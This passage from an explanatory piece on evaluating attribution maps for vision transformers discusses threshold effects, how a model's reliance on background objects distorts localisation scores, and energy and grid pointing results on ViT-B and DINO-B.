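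Thresholds can have an even larger effect. In one test, Bousselham and colleagues rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and treat everything above 0.5 as the object. Raw attention then overlaps with the labelled points by only 0.9 percent, compared with 48.4 percent for LeGrad. They observe that raw attention tends to have a few very bright spots, often in the background. One such spot is enough to push the rest of the map below the threshold. A speckled map from integrated gradients would be vulnerable to the same problem.

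### When the model uses the background

All these tests score the model together with the explanation method. Zhang and colleagues report failure cases in which the network highlighted a faucet when the target was a sink, and confused skis with ski poles. They attribute these errors to how often the objects appear together. If they are right, the maps may correctly show what the network relied on even though they miss the object, like the map that marked the butterfly's leaf.

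A high localisation score supports a map only if the model relies on the object, which is often what the user wanted to learn from the map. If a model takes 70 percent of its evidence for "skis" from the poles and the snow, a perfectly faithful map would score 30 percent in the energy game, while a method that outlined the skis without using the model would score 100 percent. The choice of model also affects the energy score more than the choice between the two gradient methods. Moving from ViT-B to DINO-B raises the score of input-times-gradient by 14.7 points, while switching to integrated gradients on ViT-B raises it by 3.2.

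Reliance on the background affects the grid pointing game less, because snow in the same quarter as the skis counts as correct. A faithful map would still lose points if the model also used snow from a neighbouring photograph, which global attention allows, but this should be rare when the four photographs show different classes. Background reliance is therefore a plausible explanation for low energy scores, but a much weaker one for the grid scores of 32.7 and 39.9 on ViT-B.
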